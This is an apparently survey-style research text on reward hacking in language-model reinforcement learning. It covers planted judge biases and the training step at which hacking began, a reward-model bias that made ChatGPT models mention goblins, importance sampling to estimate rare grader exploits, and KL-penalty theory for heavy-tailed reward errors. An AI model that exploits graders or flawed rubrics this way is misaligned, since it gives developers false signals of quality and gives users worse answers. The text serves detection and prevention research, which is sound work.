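Exploits of a language-model judge are harder to detect than tampered tests. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made them detectable by adding known biases to the reward. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second added 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature. The features were specific words, a specific format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, one about following instructions and one about health.

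Six of the eight runs ended in hacking. Blessings never took over in the instruction dataset, and the special format never took over in the health dataset. The researchers suggest that these features were too rare there for the policy to discover in time. In the six runs with hacking, it began between step 68 and step 478, although the bonus was always the same size.

Wang and colleagues explain the differences with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer has it:

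| Dataset | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |

In both datasets, the higher a feature's odds ratio, the earlier it took over. With only three runs per dataset, this pattern would appear in both by chance one time in 36. It also makes sense in theory, because training that makes good answers more common also makes their features more common. The tilted distribution has the same property. The researchers calculated the odds ratios from the first 60 steps of training, but a developer could try to estimate them before training by labeling answers from the untrained policy.

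A policy's ability to produce a feature also matters. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded at least 95% of the time for words, blessings and self-praise, but only 66% of the time for the format. The format also spread unusually slowly after its onset, taking about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. Before training, a developer can test a suspected exploit the same way, by asking the policy to use it and counting how often it succeeds.

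It is easy to tell when an answer exploits a planted bias, but ordinary rubrics have flaws that nobody planted. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) train a policy against one judge and evaluate it with a panel of three leading models from different families. They look for mistakes by the training judge and for rubrics that leave out something important. Anyone labeling samples should check for both, because an answer can meet every criterion of a rubric and still be bad.

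MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a case from a real product. OpenAI created a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, but the reward model scored answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures higher than otherwise similar answers. Trained models learned to mention such creatures, and OpenAI fine-tuned new models on their outputs, which strengthened the tendency. Adding and removing creatures in sampled answers could have revealed the reward model's bias before training. But a forecast based only on the first policy would have underestimated how common the mentions would become, because each new model started out mentioning creatures more often than the last.

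### Tracking an exploit while it is rare

A developer could also start training and try to estimate whether a known exploit is becoming more likely before it appears in ordinary samples. EleutherAI tested importance sampling for this purpose. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on examples of exploits and saved copies of the model along the way. They then estimated how often each copy would exploit flawed graders:

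1. Fine-tune another copy, called the donor, to give exploitative answers without any reasoning.
2. Let the donor reason before it answers, and keep the opening words of the reasoning when it ends in an exploit.
3. Give these opening words to the model under study and let it finish.
4. Multiply each successful exploit by the probability of the opening under the model under study, divided by its probability under the donor.

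The early estimates were far too low. At the first checkpoint, the estimated exploit rate was about 3 in a billion, while the actual rate was about 3 in 10,000. At later checkpoints, some estimates were above 1, which is impossible for a probability and suggests that a few openings had very large weights.

The donor's openings usually contained plans to exploit the grader, but most early exploits didn't come from such plans. At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of the successful exploits had no words like "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning and looked accidental. The sampler was therefore estimating how often the model hacks deliberately, and deliberate hacks are only a small part of all its hacks at this stage.

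The trend was much more useful. The researchers used how fast the estimates rose over the first few checkpoints to predict which kinds of exploit would eventually exceed a rate of 10%. The six cases that exceeded 10% all ranked above the ten that didn't. When Claude wrote the openings instead, the ranking was close to chance, and so was a ranking based on how likely the model was to write known examples of exploits.

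The perfect ranking is weaker evidence than it seems. Eight of the ten negative cases came from control models that had not been trained on exploits, so the method mostly had to distinguish models trained to hack from models that weren't. The trend might also be less reliable in reinforcement learning, where a policy has to discover exploits itself instead of being fine-tuned on them.

### When does a KL penalty help?

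A KL penalty gives no protection against heavy-tailed scores. To find out when it does help, Kwa and colleagues write the score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the reward model's error. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, loosening the penalty makes the average quality of the optimal policy's answers rise without limit. If X is heavy-tailed, a policy can earn a very high reward with only a small KL penalty and no gain in quality.

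For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability t⁻³, for any t above 1. One answer in a billion then has an error above 1,000. A policy that produces such answers once in 1,000 times gains about 1.5 points of average reward, at a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. Producing errors above one million once in a million times gains the same 1.5 points at a divergence of 0.00003 nats. With this distribution, the more extreme the error, the less divergence the policy needs for the same gain. If the error instead exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ, a light tail, producing errors above 1,000 once in 1,000 times gains about one point at a divergence of about 1 nat.

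If the tail were heavy, the normalizing constant Z would be infinite, so there would be no tilted distribution to sample from. Even then, training might not find the extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues point out that policies with high reward and low divergence are only one family of good solutions, and which kind a run reaches depends on how training proceeds.

A light tail isn't enough for safety either. Pass/fail rewards are always light-tailed because they have an upper limit. Most runs in *SimHack* used such rewards with a KL penalty, and hacking still took over in many of them. The usual β was 0.001, and a hack scored three points more than a program that compiled but failed. By the earlier rule of thumb, the penalty would stop hacks from overtaking these failed programs only if hacks were more than e³⁰⁰⁰ times rarer than them.

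The assumption that error is independent of quality also matters. To adapt an example from Kwa and colleagues, suppose quality follows a normal curve with standard deviation 1, and the reward model scores answers perfectly except when their quality is between −1 and 1, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre answers with large errors. However high the score threshold, the average quality of accepted answers never exceeds 1. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence between error and quality may explain why policies overoptimize reward models that appear light-tailed.

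Penalizing the Rényi divergence can limit the damage from heavy tails, since it penalizes large increases in probability more strongly than the KL divergence does. One version is log Σ q(x)²/p(x), where q is the policy and p is the reference distribution. In the example where one answer in a billion becomes one in 1,000, this version gives 6.9 nats, while the KL divergence gives 0.013. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence also limits the gain in reward for heavy-tailed scores whose tails fall at least as fast as exp(−tᶿ) for some positive θ.

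With a limit on this version of the divergence, the ideal policy gives each answer that scores above a threshold t a probability proportional to p(x) · (r(x) − t), and gives every other answer zero probability. A developer who trains with such a limit should sample from this distribution instead of the tilted one. Open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so Zhang and colleagues had to make the rewards heavy-tailed artificially in one set of experiments and used attacks on reward models in another.

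### What samples reveal about the tail

Ordinary sampling can miss rare exploits with very high scores. Suppose a reward model's scores follow a normal curve with standard deviation 1, except for an exploit that has probability one in a million and scores 50 points above average. A sample of 30,000 answers would miss the exploit 97% of the time, and the scores would then look light-tailed. At β = 1, the exploit would still make up almost all of the tilted distribution. Kwa and colleagues therefore also used an optimizer to search for high-scoring strings, but they note that their search covered only a small part of the possible inputs.

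Scores alone also show only the tail of the reward, which combines an answer's quality with scoring error. If the reward is light-tailed, the error usually is too, because a heavy tail in the error would have to be cancelled out by a heavy tail in quality. If the reward is heavy-tailed, someone has to label high-scoring answers to find out whether the extreme scores come from excellent answers or from scoring errors.

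Samplers that use the score can reach further into the tail of high scores. Wang-Landau sampling, for example, estimates S(s), the log-probability of score s before training. A developer can plot S(s) + s/β, the log of that score's weight after tilting, and look for a second peak far above ordinary scores. If that peak is higher than the first and about as wide, the penalty is too weak to keep an ideal policy away from answers with those scores. But if the sampler never reaches some high-scoring answers, the plot won't show their peak.

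A reward model with a limited input length has finitely many inputs, so its scores have a maximum and, strictly speaking, cannot be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a reward as heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well.
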